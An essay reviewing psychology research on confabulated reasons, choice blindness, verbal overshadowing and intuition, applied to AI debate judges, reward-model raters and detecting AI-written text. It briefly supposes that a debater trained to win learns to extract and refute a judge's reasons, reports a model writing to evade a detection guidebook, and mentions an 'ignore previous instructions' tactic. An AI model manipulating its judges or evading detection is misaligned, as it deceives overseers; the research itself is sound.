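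*Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome* (Johansson, Hall and colleagues, 2005) reports the original experiment, in which 120 people saw fifteen pairs of photographs of women's faces and pointed to the face they found more attractive in each pair. For some pairs, they then picked up the chosen photograph and explained their choice. On three of the fifteen trials, the experimenter used a card trick to hand them the photograph they had rejected.

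Participants noticed 13% of these swaps at the time. Including every later claim to have noticed something raised the total to no more than 26%. Participants noticed more swaps when they had unlimited time to choose, but they did not notice more when the two faces were very different than when they were similar. Of the people who had noticed nothing, 84% said they would notice such a swap in an imaginary experiment.

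Some of the explanations were certainly false. One participant had picked a blonde woman but then said that she chose the face for its dark hair. Other explanations fitted only the face the participant had actually chosen, as when someone praised the woman's smile although the woman in the swapped photo was not smiling. Many were too general to assign to either face. On average, people explained the swapped choices with as much confidence, detail and feeling as their actual choices.

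A listener therefore cannot tell a true reason from a confabulated one by how sure or specific the speaker sounds. People's ordinary reasons may still be true. Someone holding a photograph she wrongly believes she chose may just look at it and say what is attractive about it. She has lost track of which photograph she chose, but she may have known why she chose it. Johansson and colleagues had no doubt that most participants would have caught the swaps if asked to look for them.

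A later experiment asked about opinions that people might be expected to know better than their taste in strangers' faces. In *Lifting the Veil of Morality*, Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012) asked 160 people in a park to rate twelve moral statements from 1 (complete disagreement) to 9 (complete agreement). Half rated general principles and half rated issues then in the Swedish news, such as whether the state should monitor email to fight terrorism. When participants turned back to the first page, a strip of paper had stuck to the back of the clipboard and uncovered new wording. Two of the statements they were about to discuss now had the opposite meaning, next to the same rating. The experimenter read the new position back to them ("so you do agree that...") and asked them to explain it.

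People noticed 41% of the reversals immediately, typically saying they must have misread the question. Still, 69% of participants accepted at least one reversal, and 53% argued unmistakably for the opposite of what they had marked a few minutes earlier. People were more likely to notice a reversal when they had a strong opinion on the statement, but they missed almost a third of the reversals even where they had marked 1 or 9. Participants who said they held strong moral opinions in general were no better at noticing reversals than others.

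People argued the other side easily, which may be to their credit. Many of these questions have respectable arguments on both sides, and Hall and colleagues suggested that the experiment may reveal a flexibility that is otherwise hard to see. For someone overseeing judges, though, this ease means that a fluent and relevant defence of a verdict is weak evidence of how the judge reached it.

People can also make the reverse mistake. *The right face at the wrong place* (Vogel, Hall and colleagues, 2024) found that participants very confidently rejected a face they had wanted if they had reached it by the wrong movement. They seem to have relied more on their hand movement than on whether they liked the face.

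### Guided interviews

If people fail to notice a swap because nobody has helped them recall the choice, better questions should help them notice it. Petitmengin, Remillieux and colleagues (2013), in *A gap in Nisbett and Wilson's findings?*, repeated the experiment with 30 students and added a long interview after one of the three swapped choices. The interviewer left the photograph face down and helped the student recall the moment of choosing by asking what they had looked at first, what happened then, and how they knew that they had decided. The interviewer never asked "why", because that invites people to justify the choice instead of describing it. At the end, the student turned the photograph over.

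Students detected 80% of the swaps with the interview, counting those they reported later, and 33% without it. Petitmengin and colleagues concluded that people are usually unaware of how they decide but can become aware of it with skilled help.

The result is striking, but it supports a narrower conclusion. The interviewer repeatedly asked the students to picture the faces, which alone would make it easier to spot the wrong one. The interviewer also knew which photographs had been swapped. A student who notices the wrong face has shown a good memory for the face she chose, not knowledge of why she preferred it. The students described their choices much more fully, in about 2,900 words instead of 208, but their success at spotting swaps doesn't show whether those descriptions were true.

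The method is also slow. The interviews lasted 17 to 45 minutes and were about choices people had made in about three seconds. Developers might use such interviews to audit a few verdicts, but not the many thousands that go into training a reward model.

### People who rate AI replies

Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, tested for choice blindness in the kind of judgement that developers use to train AI. Fifty people recruited online chose the better of two AI replies in each of twenty pairs. For half the pairs, they then wrote a justification on a page that showed only the chosen reply. On four occasions, the page instead showed the rejected reply, under a heading that identified it as the participant's choice.

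Participants objected to 9% of the 200 swaps, and 39 of the 50 never objected. In one case, the question was why Lucifer is called the morning star. The participant had chosen a reply about the planet Venus, but after the swap defended the rejected reply, which said that Lucifer was itself a planet, as "specific and accurate".

The true rate of blindness is probably lower than 91%. Two language models sorted the justifications and counted a swap as detected only if the participant said outright that they had not chosen that reply. A participant who only complained about the reply's quality counted as blind. By a looser standard, 40% of participants showed some awareness. Nine people who had never objected described the trick afterwards. Some justifications also fitted the reply the participant had originally chosen. Wu cites measurements of pupil size, published in 2025, which suggest that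 some people register a swap without reporting it.

Many of the choices may also have been close. The participants agreed with the existing human labels for these pairs only 56% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. People have little reason to remember which of two similar replies they preferred.

The experiment bears more directly on the written reasons that some developers collect along with raters' verdicts than on the verdicts themselves. Raters can produce a plausible reason for either reply, so a developer who trains a system on those reasons may be training it on confabulations. Wu takes the experiment to show that the preferences used in training are unstable, but it doesn't show this directly. Participants gave their verdicts before the replies were swapped, and nobody swaps replies in ordinary rating work.

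AI judges have a similar problem with a different cause. Wu asked fifteen AI models to choose between two replies, then calmly told each model that it had preferred the other one. Nine corrected the false claim almost every time, but the models could reread what they had written about their first choice. When they had given a choice without reasoning, one model, DeepSeek-R1, accepted the false claim in 52% of cases, up from 1.5%. Six models still corrected it nearly every time, presumably by comparing the two replies again. A model can reread its reasoning or compare the replies again without having observed how it made its first choice.

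### Stating how much each cue counted

A person may know which cues mattered and still not know how much each one counted. Psychologists study this with a method called policy capturing. They ask someone to judge a long series of cases that differ in the same few respects, such as patients with different test scores, and work out which weights on the cues best predict the judgements. They then ask the person how much weight each cue had, and compare the answers with the calculated weights.

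Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein reviewed such studies in 1971. Most had tested clinical psychologists diagnosing patients or stockbrokers assessing shares. Every study that allowed a comparison found serious discrepancies between the weights people said they gave to each factor and the weights they actually used. Nisbett and Wilson were more impressed that almost all the studies found at least some agreement, which was more than they had found in their own experiments. They attributed this to professional training, since a stockbroker has learned which figures ought to count and can name them without observing how he or she reaches a judgement. They suggested asking stockbrokers to state a colleague's weights as well, to see whether they knew their own any better.

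People may also have done badly in the studies because they had to state their weights as numbers. In 1989 and 1992, Barbara Reilly and Michael Doherty instead showed people several sets of weights, and many could identify the one derived from their own verdicts. A judge might likewise recognise an accurate account of their own habits, but someone would first have to collect enough of the judge's verdicts to write that account, and know which cues to include.

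The best recent evidence for introspective access comes from Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025), in *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*. They pointed out that the older studies assumed everyone weighs all the cues and adds the results. Many people take short cuts, such as deciding by the most important cue alone, and a researcher who fits the wrong formula to their choices will wrongly conclude that they don't know how they decide. In the new data, only 40% of participants chose in the way the older studies assumed.

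Participants made 100 choices between two homes to rent, or between two films, with nine attributes listed for each option. One home might have a better kitchen but more traffic nearby. Afterwards, participants stated how much weight they gave each attribute and which shortcuts they used. The researchers compared these statements with the models that best fitted each person's choices. The average correlation between stated and fitted weights was 0.80 and 0.86 in two experiments on homes, and 0.57 for films. The researchers also asked 147 decision scientists to predict the result for homes. Their average prediction was 0.44, and none guessed higher than 0.80.

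The high figures partly reflect easy cases. In the experiments on homes, about half the participants decided by a single attribute and only had to name it. Excluding these participants, the correlations were still 0.75 and 0.82. People were less accurate about their shortcuts. Between 35% and 47% named the full combination correctly, compared with about 17% expected from guessing.

Morris and colleagues also ran the comparison with observers, the test that Nisbett and Wilson had set, and made it harder for participants to outperform observers than it had been in 1977. Each observer saw all the choices of one participant and earned more money for describing that person's method accurately. The participants earned nothing extra for accuracy but still knew their own weights better. Their average correlation was 0.17 higher than the observers' for homes and 0.25 higher for films. They must have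 had some information that the choices did not reveal, and introspection is the most likely source.

They passed it in favourable conditions, though. The attributes were listed, all of them were sensible grounds for a choice, and the researchers had told participants at the start to notice how they were choosing. The study included no hidden influence, such as the order of the options. Individual accuracy ranged from near perfect to worse than chance. Participants who rated themselves as insightful were not reliably more accurate, so a judge's feeling of knowing their own reasons is a poor guide to whether they do.

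### Which cues people report well

Much of the disagreement arises because the experiments used different cues. People who choose a home for its kitchen see the kitchen named as a feature, and everyone agrees that a kitchen is a reason to choose a home. But no shopper thinks of being at the right-hand end of a table as a reason to prefer a stocking. Nisbett and Wilson expected accurate reports when the real cause comes easily to mind, seems plausible and has few plausible alternatives. They thought that a car mechanic, for instance, could say fairly accurately which signs pointed to the ignition. The judge of a debate should be able to report which stated fact or step in a calculation decided the matter.

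They expected people to report poorly on the influence of the order in which they meet things, of comparisons with whatever came just before, and of their surroundings. They also expected people to overlook manner and tone of voice, for which we have few words, and things that don't happen. The last of these could explain why the letter seems wrong. Perhaps the author always asks after the judge's garden and this time didn't, so the judge can't find the problem by rereading what the letter says.

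Style is especially difficult because people can get the direction of its influence backwards. In another of the 1977 experiments, students watched one of two versions of an interview with a teacher who had a European accent. He was warm in one and cold and intolerant in the other, but he looked and sounded much the same in both. Students who saw the cold version found his appearance, mannerisms and accent irritating. They denied that disliking him had affected those ratings, and said instead that his accent and mannerisms had made them dislike him. In the same way, a judge who dislikes a rude debater might find the debater's arguments weak and sincerely believe that the weak arguments caused the dislike.

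Word choice falls somewhere in between. A judge may quote a suspicious word and be wrong about how it affected their judgement. The students who said "Tide" remembered the words "ocean" and "moon" but did not connect them with their answer.

People can state a prior as a number, but they may not know how much it affected their verdict. Nisbett and Wilson described an experiment in which students learned how one person had behaved in several situations, then guessed how people on average would behave in them. The example strongly affected their guesses in some situations and had no effect in others, but the students reported relying on it moderately every time. The judge who has heard a rumour of forgery might likewise say that it counted "a little", whether it decided the verdict or made no difference.

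Asking people whether a particular cue influenced them does not solve the problem, because they can be wrong either way. The shoppers denied a real influence. In another experiment, a power saw ran in the corridor while students watched a film, and 55% of them said the noise had lowered their ratings, although it hadn't. Judges who learn that style can sway people may start to report influences that had no effect on them. Varying the cue and comparing the verdicts is more reliable than asking. If the judge says that one word gave the letter away, Alice can ask for a test in which other people who know the author read the letter with that word replaced.

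## What demanding reasons does to a judgement

A judge can be wrong about why a letter sounds forged and still be right that it is forged. In a debate, however, the judge may have to state a reason before reaching a verdict. A debater can ask what is wrong with the letter, then attack the judge's answer. Having to find a reason, or hearing it refuted, may change the verdict.

### Describing a face

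In 1990, the psychologists Jonathan Schooler and Tonya Engstler-Schooler showed students a video of a bank robbery. Half the students then wrote a description of the robber, while the other half listed American states and their capitals. All the students then tried to pick the robber out of a line-up of eight faces. Those who had described him were less likely to succeed, by 25 percentage points in one experiment and 22 in another. Schooler and Engstler-Schooler called this effect verbal overshadowing.

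Later studies found a smaller effect, about 12% on average, and even that may have been too high, because studies that found nothing were less likely to be published. To settle the size of the effect, Alogna, Attaya and colleagues (2014), in *Registered Replication Report*, pooled results from 31 laboratories that followed a single plan, registered in advance. Because of a mistake in the plan, participants described the robber straight after the video and then did a crossword for 20 minutes before seeing the line-up. Describing him lowered their success rate by only 4 points, give or take about 3. After one laboratory noticed the mistake, 22 of them repeated the experiment in the same order as the original, which had found a 25-point drop. Participants did the crossword first and saw the line-up straight after describing the robber. This time describing him lowered the success rate by 16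 points, and all 22 laboratories found a drop.

The timing matters for debate because a judge who says what is wrong with a letter will often give a verdict soon afterwards. But as Alogna and colleagues pointed out, changing the order altered both the delay between seeing and describing and the delay between describing and choosing. Developers could have the judge wait before giving a verdict, but that would help only if the harm comes from choosing immediately after describing, not if it comes from describing something seen a while ago.

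It is also unclear whether describing the robber damaged people's memory or only made them more cautious. When people who had described him made a mistake, they were more likely than the others to say he wasn't in the line-up, and less likely to pick an innocent man. The robber was always in the line-up, so caution could only make them less accurate, but it would have helped if all the men had been innocent.

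The comparison with debate is also loose because a judge can reread the letter, whereas a witness cannot watch the robbery again. But the judge also relies on memory, in the form of knowledge about the author from years of correspondence that the judge cannot reread during the debate. The judge has probably never put that knowledge into words.

### Jams and posters

Asking people for reasons can also change their preferences. In *Thinking too much*, Wilson and Schooler (1991) had 49 students rate strawberry jams that experts had already rated. Some students first analysed why they liked or disliked each jam. Their ratings had a correlation of 0.11 with the experts', compared with 0.55 for students who had written about something unrelated. In a second study, 243 students chose university courses. Students who analysed their reasons, and those who had to evaluate every attribute of every course,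 made choices that agreed less with expert opinion.

Wilson and Schooler's explanation was that analysing reasons draws attention to the wrong criteria. A student might like a jam for its overall taste, which is hard to describe, but write about its chunkiness and then rate it on that basis. This goes beyond confabulation, which is giving a false reason, because the student also adopts the opinion that the false reason supports.

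Newell and Shanks, who had questioned the stocking study, also questioned this one in The MIT Press Reader's *What the Science Actually Says About Unconscious Decision Making*. The students may have matched their ratings to their reasons because they expected the researchers to check for consistency. Most also tasted all five jams before explaining any opinions, so they may have partly forgotten the flavours and relied on whatever was easiest to describe. Five students in an early version gave their reasons after each jam and agreed more closely with the experts, but five people are too few to be conclusive.

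Expert opinion is also a questionable standard for taste, because there is nothing wrong with liking a jam that experts dislike. Wilson, Lisle and colleagues (1993), in *Introspecting About Reasons Can Reduce Post-Choice Satisfaction*, therefore used people's own satisfaction with their choice as the standard. They showed 43 women five posters: a Monet, a Van Gogh and three humorous ones, such as a cat on a rope with the caption "Gimme a Break". Half the women wrote down why they liked or disliked each poster, after being told that nobody would collect their answers. The others wrote about their studies and career plans. Each woman then privately chose a poster to take home.

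Of the women who had not analysed their reasons, 95% took one of the two paintings, compared with 64% of those who had. A researcher telephoned the women an average of 25 days later to ask whether they still had the poster, whether they had hung it up and how much they liked it. Those who had analysed their reasons were less satisfied than the others, although they had liked their chosen posters just as much at the time.

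The women's written reasons suggest how this happened. The women gave about twice as many reasons for liking each humorous poster as for disliking it, although women who gave no reasons hardly ever wanted one. Apparently it is easier to say what is good about a funny cat poster than about a Monet. Each woman's ratings then closely followed her reasons, with an average correlation of 0.93. Wilson and colleagues think that the reasons faded over the following weeks and the women's usual taste returned.

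This explanation fits the drop in satisfaction among women who took a humorous poster, but the researchers reached only six of them. Women who took a painting after analysing their reasons were also somewhat less satisfied than those who took one without doing so. The explanation doesn't obviously predict this, since most of them would presumably have taken a painting anyway.

The effect was much stronger among women who had taken few art courses than among the others, although the study was too small to establish the difference. Wilson and colleagues suggest that people who know a subject well have more consistent opinions about it, so any reason they think of will probably support the opinion they already hold. If so, having to give reasons may do less to change the judgement of someone who has read the author's letters for years. But experience may not protect people who know a subject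 well without having the words for it.

The jam study does not show that people should trust their unconscious minds, though it has become well known as proof of that. An experiment with almost 400 participants did not support a bolder claim, that people make better complex choices if something distracts them from thinking. That result doesn't count against the jam study, which tested the effect of looking for reasons. Wilson and colleagues also stressed that they were not criticising all introspection. Attending to a feeling without trying to explain it does not seem to disrupt it, and analysing reasons should do little harm where the real reasons are easy to state, as when judging a can opener. So a developer could ask the judge how strongly the letter sounds wrong without asking why.

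### Verdicts that outlast their reasons

People sometimes keep a judgement even after losing every reason they gave for it. In 2000, Jonathan Haidt and two colleagues told 31 students a story about an adult brother and sister who have sex once while on holiday. They use two kinds of contraception, enjoy it, keep it secret and feel closer afterwards. Most students said it was wrong. When they mentioned birth defects or emotional harm, the interviewer reminded them that the story ruled these out. Many ended up saying they couldn't explain why it was wrong but just knew it was. The share of students who found the act acceptable rose only from 20% to 32%. Haidt and his colleagues called this moral dumbfounding, and Haidt took it as evidence that moral judgements come from quick feelings and that people look for reasons afterwards.

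Royzman, Kim and Leeman (2015), in *The curious tale of Julie and Mark*, replied that the students had a good reason: they didn't believe the story. They asked 24 students to rate, from 0 to 100, how believable it was that the relationship would not suffer, and the average rating was about 25. The claim that nobody would suffer any bad consequences scored 20.

Royzman and colleagues then repeated the interview with 28 other students. Nineteen of those who disapproved heard a prepared counterargument that ended by stating that no harm had occurred or would occur. None of them changed their verdict, but most withdrew at least one reason, and thirteen now agreed they had no strong reason and just felt it was wrong. Yet every student who disapproved still expected bad consequences. When the interviewers pointed out the inconsistency, the students admitted they should not have withdrawn their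 reasons. Most said they had felt pressed to withdraw them, or had thought they were supposed to answer as if the story were true.

In a third study, Royzman and colleagues looked for people who had no reason to disapprove. Of 53 students, 14 believed both that the act was harmless and that breaking a moral norm is wrong only if it harms someone. Four of the 14 had still called the act wrong. After interviews about the contradiction, only one still disapproved and could not resolve it.

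That number may be too low. McHugh, McGann and colleagues objected in *Reasons or Rationalisations* that people may agree with a reason a researcher offers even though it had nothing to do with their verdict. In their study of 110 people, 12 of the 22 who said there was nothing wrong with Julie and Mark's behaviour also endorsed a reason for condemning it. They therefore set aside only people who had both endorsed a reason and mentioned it in their own words. Of the 52 people who remained, eight said that the act was wrong but that they couldn't think of a reason. None of those who remained under Royzman's stricter rule said this. *Searching for moral dumbfounding* (McHugh, McGann and colleagues, 2017) had found rates between 16% and 32% in computer-based tasks, depending on how dumbfounding was defined.

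A person who fails to write down a reason may still have one, so eight in 52 is not a firm figure either. Both sides agree that the counterarguments changed few verdicts, and for debate this matters more than their dispute. In the study of 110 people, 87 called the act wrong before reading the counterarguments and 86 did afterwards. If Royzman and colleagues are right, many people had good grounds to keep their verdict, because the interviewer had told them to ignore their reason but had not refuted it. If a debater did the same to a judge, the judge could stop mentioning a doubt but still decide by it, and the debaters would then be arguing about something that no longer affected the outcome.

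An experiment by Craig Anderson, Mark Lepper and Lee Ross (1980) is better evidence that people cling to errors than the story of Julie and Mark, because people disagree about whether it is an error to say that Julie and Mark did wrong. The researchers gave people case studies suggesting either that risk-takers make better firefighters or that they make worse ones, then told them the cases were fictitious. People went on believing what the cases had suggested, almost as if they had not been told. Anderson and his colleagues thought this was partly because people had come up with explanations for what they read. Someone who has worked out why a bold firefighter would do well still has that explanation after learning that the evidence was made up.

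### When having to answer for a judgement helps

Demanding reasons can also improve a judgement, and courts and scientific journals demand them for that purpose. Psychologists study this as accountability, the expectation that one may have to justify one's beliefs or actions to others. In *Accounting for the Effects of Accountability* (1999), Jennifer Lerner and Philip Tetlock reviewed the experiments and found that accountability sometimes reduces bias, sometimes has no effect and sometimes makes bias worse. It is most likely to make people think carefully and self-critically if they learn of it before they form an opinion and don't know the audience's views. The audience should also be well informed, have a legitimate reason to ask, care about accuracy, and be more interested in how people reach a decision than in which decision they reach.

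Each condition guards against an easier way of satisfying the audience. People tend to agree with an audience whose views they know, and to defend a position they have already committed to. Tetlock had shown in 1983 that timing matters. People who read evidence from a murder case usually gave too much weight to whichever evidence came first, but not if they knew before reading that they would have to justify their verdict. Telling them afterwards did not help.

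A debate can meet some of these conditions. Developers can tell judges at the outset that someone will review how they reached their verdicts, without revealing the reviewer's opinion. But Alice and Bob are also an audience for the judge. Their views are obvious, and they care only about the result. If the judge announces a leaning halfway through and Alice attacks it, the judge has in effect already committed to an answer and may spend the rest of the debate defending it.

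Even careful thinking about reasons may not help with a judgement like the one about the letter. In 2011, Bart de Langhe and colleagues compared people who had to justify how they made their judgements with people who were held accountable only for accuracy. Having to justify the method improved accuracy when each cue added its own fixed amount to the answer. It gave no advantage when the meaning of one cue depended on the others, so that people did better by comparing each case with similar ones they remembered. The meaning of a phrase in a letter often depends on the rest of the letter in this way. "Warmest regards" might be normal for the author in a cheerful letter but very odd in an angry one.

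These results are compatible with the jam study. Accountability helps people notice evidence they would have skipped and weigh it more evenly. It helps most when the evidence can be put into words, and less when people must compare a sound with remembered sounds, or one letter with a hundred others. In a single study in 2000, McMackin and Slovic found that giving reasons made people less accurate on a task that called for intuition and more accurate on one that called for analysis.

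An alternative is to hold people accountable for results, which can work better than Lerner and Tetlock's review suggests. Welton Chang, Tetlock and others reported in 2017 on a forecasting tournament with more than a thousand participants. Forecasters held accountable for their accuracy did better than those held accountable for their reasoning, and both groups did better than forecasters who were not held accountable for either. But the organisers could later check which forecasts came true. Developers want to use debate on questions where they have no such check, although they could include some questions with known answers to see how well their judges are doing.

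### Two predictions for a debate judge

Suppose the letter is a forgery. The judge started with even odds and is now 86% confident that the letter is forged, because it sounds wrong. Alice asks for a reason. The judge looks for one and says the author would never write "cordially". Alice produces an old letter in which the author used the word. The first prediction is that some judges in this position will abandon a correct verdict because the reason they stated for it was false.

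How much the judge should lower their confidence depends on whether "cordially" was what made the letter sound wrong. If it was the whole cause, Alice has removed the evidence and the judge should return to 50%. If the judge made up the reason on the spot, her discovery is almost no evidence about the letter and the judge should stay at 86%. A judge who thinks the two equally likely should settle on 68%, halfway between. Since people often can't tell a real reason from a made-up one, the judge can't reliably work out which figure is right.

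The second prediction is that a judge can keep a wrong verdict after its stated reason has been refuted. For example, a genuine letter may sound wrong to the judge only because of a rumour. The judge again blames "cordially", and Alice again shows that the author used the word. This time she is also right that the letter is genuine, but the judge's impression remains, and the judge may find another reason or just say that something is still off.

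The second prediction has better support, because the people who read about firefighters kept a belief after losing the evidence for it. The first goes beyond the poster study, in which people changed their choices to fit the reasons they could find, but nobody refuted those reasons. The studies that gave people counterarguments about Julie and Mark suggest that people may hardly change a strong verdict at all. Judges are probably most likely to give way when they have a faint impression and little experience of the author, and least likely when they have a strong feeling, even if it came from a rumour.

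Researchers could test both predictions using letters whose authorship they know. Each judge would give a private verdict and state a reason. Some judges would then see a debater refute that reason, while others would see a debater refute a reason they had never mentioned. All of them would then give a second private verdict. Comparing the two groups would show how much of any change came from judges losing their own reason. The second verdict has to be private because, as Royzman's students showed, people may withdraw a reason aloud and still believe it.

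If judges do give way, training could make the problem worse. Alice could win without showing that the letter is genuine, by getting the judge to offer a reason and then refuting it. A system rewarded for winning would learn to ask for reasons it can easily refute.

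## When an unexplained judgement deserves trust

If asking a judge for reasons can make a good verdict worse and fail to correct a bad one, developers need another way to decide which unexplained verdicts to trust. They can look at how the judge learned to make such judgements.

### Two conditions

In 2009, the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein tried to work out where they disagreed about intuition. Kahneman was known for experiments on errors in people's intuitions, and Klein for field studies of professionals whose intuitions were good. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*, they reported that they agreed most of the time. Both accepted Herbert Simon's view that skilled intuition is just recognition. A cue in the situation brings back a memory that provides the answer.

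An unexplained judgement deserves trust only if the environment is regular enough that some cues indicate what is going on or what will happen next. The person must also have had a chance to learn those cues through long practice with prompt, clear feedback. They don't need to know what the cues are. A small child can tell dogs from cats by real differences between them without being able to list any.

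Kahneman and Klein's best example is a 1993 study by Crandall and Getchell-Reiter of nurses who cared for newborns in intensive care. The nurses could tell that a baby was developing a dangerous infection before the blood tests came back positive. Their judgements were usually right, but at first they couldn't explain them. The researchers asked them about particular babies and gradually identified the cues. Some had never appeared in the medical literature, and a few were the opposite of the signs of infection in adults. Crandall and another colleague confirmed the findings at a second hospital and created a programme to teach the cues to new nurses.

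The judge of the letter only partly meets the conditions. Years of correspondence have given the judge good practice in recognising how the author writes, so the judge may be right that this letter is unusual. But the judge has probably never seen a forgery of the author's letters, so has had no chance to learn how a forgery differs from a letter the author wrote while ill or in a hurry.

### A firefighter, a stock picker and a rater

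Klein and his colleagues found that commanders at a fire usually thought of only one plan. They imagined carrying it out and used it if they foresaw no problems. This works because buildings that are about to collapse tend to give early signs, and a commander who misreads the signs soon finds out. But a commander with decades of experience of house fires has had no practice with a skyscraper whose steel frame has lost its heat shielding.

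A stock picker gets plenty of feedback, since prices change all day, but can learn almost nothing from it. If public information showed that a share was about to rise, investors would already have bought it and raised its price. Some stock pickers succeed anyway by luck and conclude that they are skilled. They may have a real skill at a different task. An analyst can be good at predicting whether a company will sell its products but bad at predicting whether its shares are underpriced. Kahneman and Klein call such uneven skill fractionated expertise and think most professionals have it.

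People who rate AI answers are somewhere between the two. Good answers differ from bad ones in ways raters could learn, but a rater who prefers one answer to a medical question may never find out whether it was correct. Developers could provide feedback by mixing in questions with known answers and telling raters how they did. But people can be skilled at some tasks in a field and not at others, so raters who improved on those questions might not improve on the ones nobody can check.

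Feedback can also mislead. Kahneman and Klein describe an early twentieth-century doctor who often had a feeling that a patient on his ward was about to develop typhoid. He checked by examining the patient's tongue with his fingers, but he didn't wash his hands between patients, so his predictions came true because he was infecting people. Raters could get into a similar loop. If they take a confident tone as a sign of quality, developers will train the next model to sound more confident, and the raters may then think the model has improved.

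A judge's own certainty is little help in deciding whether an unexplained judgement deserves trust. Kahneman assessed candidates for officer training in the Israeli army and felt sure he could tell how each would perform. Statistics from the training school showed that the assessments were almost worthless, but he felt just as sure about the next candidate. People tend to feel confident when the evidence fits together, even if it is weak and repetitive.

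### When a formula does better than an expert

Kahneman and Klein also review research that compares experts with simple statistical rules. In 1954, the psychologist Paul Meehl collected about 20 studies in which clinicians and a statistical rule had predicted the same things, such as how students would do at college or whether patients would become violent. The rule was more accurate in almost every study, although it used only part of the information the clinicians had. In 2000, William Grove and colleagues reviewed 136 such studies, mostly from psychology and medicine. The rule did better in 63, the clinicians did better in 8, and the two did about equally well in 65.

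The studies mostly covered outcomes that are hard to predict, where the formulas were often wrong too. When each cue is weak, a formula has the advantage of using it the same way every time. The results therefore don't mean that experts overlook obvious signs.

In 1970, Lewis Goldberg found that formulas built to imitate clinicians were almost always more accurate than the clinicians themselves. He asked 29 clinicians to decide whether patients were psychotic or neurotic based on 11 personality test scores per patient, using data from 861 patients whose diagnoses were known independently. As in policy capturing, he worked out which weights on the scores best reproduced each clinician's decisions. He then tested each clinician and the matching formula on new cases.

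A formula could do this because the clinicians were inconsistent. Suppose a clinician's judgement J is the sum of two parts. One part, M, is what the clinician's usual weights give for that patient. The other, e, is a fluctuation that has nothing to do with the patient, perhaps because the clinician is tired or has just seen a very ill person. The fluctuation makes the judgements more spread out without adding any information, so:

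accuracy of J = accuracy of M × (spread of M ÷ spread of J)

Here accuracy means correlation with the true diagnosis, and spread means standard deviation. If M has an accuracy of 0.50 and its spread is 80% of J's, the clinician's accuracy is 0.40. The formula uses only M, so its accuracy is 0.50.

In principle, e could contain real insight. For example, a clinician who noticed a rare combination of scores that the formula ignores could beat the formula. Goldberg's result suggests that such insight seldom made up for the noise, and Karelaia and Hogarth's 2008 review of many similar experiments also found that inconsistency explained much of the difference.

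A reward model is also a model of its judges, though far more flexible than Goldberg's formulas, and it may reduce their day-to-day inconsistency in the same way. It can't remove their systematic errors. If all 29 clinicians had given too much weight to the same score, all 29 formulas would have done so too. Goldberg also knew everything the clinicians had seen, because they had only 11 numbers, whereas nobody has a list of the features that make the letter sound wrong.

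### Recognising AI-written text

Researchers can test judgements of style by asking people whether a person or an AI system wrote a text, because the researchers know the answer. Jakesch, Hancock and Naaman (2022), in *Human heuristics for AI-generated language are flawed*, asked 4,600 people to judge short self-descriptions like those in job applications, dating profiles and Airbnb listings. In the main experiments, people were right 50% to 52% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Neither paying them for correct answers nor telling them immediately whether they were right improved their accuracy.

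The participants agreed with each other slightly more often than chance would explain, which suggests that they shared some wrong ideas. Jakesch and colleagues measured features of the texts and compared how those features affected verdicts with what they actually indicated, rather than relying on people's own explanations.

| Feature of the text | Effect on verdicts | What it really indicated |
|---|---|---|
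| Nonsensical content | 10.5% more likely to be taken for AI | 23% more likely to be AI |
| Repetition | 8% more likely to be taken for AI | 47% more likely to be AI |
| Grammatical problems | 5% more likely to be taken for AI | 15% less likely to be AI |
| Long words or unusual word pairs | More often taken for AI | More often human |
| Family topics or first-person words | More often taken for human | No clear difference |

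When the researchers asked a separate group only whether a text was repetitive or made no sense, a simple rule based on the group's answers identified the author 58.8% of the time. People could therefore see some useful cues, but they combined them with useless ones when they had to say who the author was.

Some people are much better than others at recognising AI-written text. For *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks are accurate and robust detectors*, Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025) hired people to read English non-fiction articles, half of them written by AI systems. Four readers who rarely or never used AI for writing flagged 57% of the AI articles as AI-written, but also about 52% of the human ones. Five readers who often used AI for writing flagged 93% of the AI articles and about 4% of the human ones. Over five rounds and 300 articles, the majority verdict of these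 five was wrong once. The inexperienced readers were almost as confident as the experienced ones, averaging 4.0 on a scale from 1 to 5, compared with 4.4.

The five readers had no training and got no feedback during the study, but their work had probably given them both. Someone who asks ChatGPT for drafts and edits them knows where the text came from and sees the same habits repeatedly. The people in Jakesch and colleagues' experiments may have had too little practice for the feedback to help. A full article also contains more cues than a short profile, and the systems that wrote the articles had become popular enough for their habits to be familiar.

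Readers explained every verdict, and the experienced ones mentioned vocabulary in 53% of their explanations, sentence structure in 36%, grammar and punctuation in 25%, originality in 24% and the sound of the quotations in 22%. They knew which words AI systems overused, such as "testament" and "crucial", whereas the inexperienced readers suspected any fancy word. One reader noticed the names in the articles, and more than 60% of those by GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, included somebody called Emily or Sarah.

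The readers' explanations don't prove that they used these cues, but the researchers tested the explanations. They paid the readers to write down their clues, compiled these into a guidebook, and told a newer model, o1-Pro, to write articles that would fool someone who followed the guidebook. The majority verdict was still right about all 60 articles in that round. Either the model couldn't follow the advice fully or the readers had cues that they hadn't written down.

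However, one of the five readers, who had caught 93% of the AI articles in the previous round, caught only 17% when o1-Pro wrote them and none once o1-Pro had the guidebook. This reader treated slang and contractions as signs of a human author, and o1-Pro used plenty of both. The majority verdict stayed accurate because the other four relied on other signs.

### Choosing the human in a conversation

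In the test that Alan Turing proposed in 1950, an interrogator exchanges messages with a person and a machine and tries to pick the person. Jones and Bergen (2026), in *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*, ran 1,023 five-minute games with students and people recruited online. They told some models to play a shy young person who knew internet culture and used slang. Interrogators picked GPT-4.5 as the person in 73% of its games when it had these instructions, so they did worse than chance. It won only 36% without the instructions. ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s, won 23%, partly because some interrogators thought it was too rude to be an AI.

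Interrogators gave a reason for their verdict after each game. They most often cited linguistic style (27%), followed by the flow of the conversation (23%). Many said only that they could "just tell". Verdicts were most accurate when the reason was how directly the witness handled questions, or that the witness didn't know something an AI would know. The most successful tactics were typing something bizarre and telling the witness to ignore its previous instructions, though the interrogators who tried these may simply have been better at the game.

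People who often used chatbots did no better than others. This doesn't necessarily contradict Russell and colleagues, because chatting with an AI system is different practice from editing its prose, and the instructions to GPT-4.5 had removed much of its usual style. Interrogators also never learned whether they had been right. In a later version with fifteen-minute games, GPT-5 still won 59% of them. Bergen says in UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans in a Classic Turing Test* that the models won by making humanlike mistakes rather than by showing how much they knew.

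### Results from 2026

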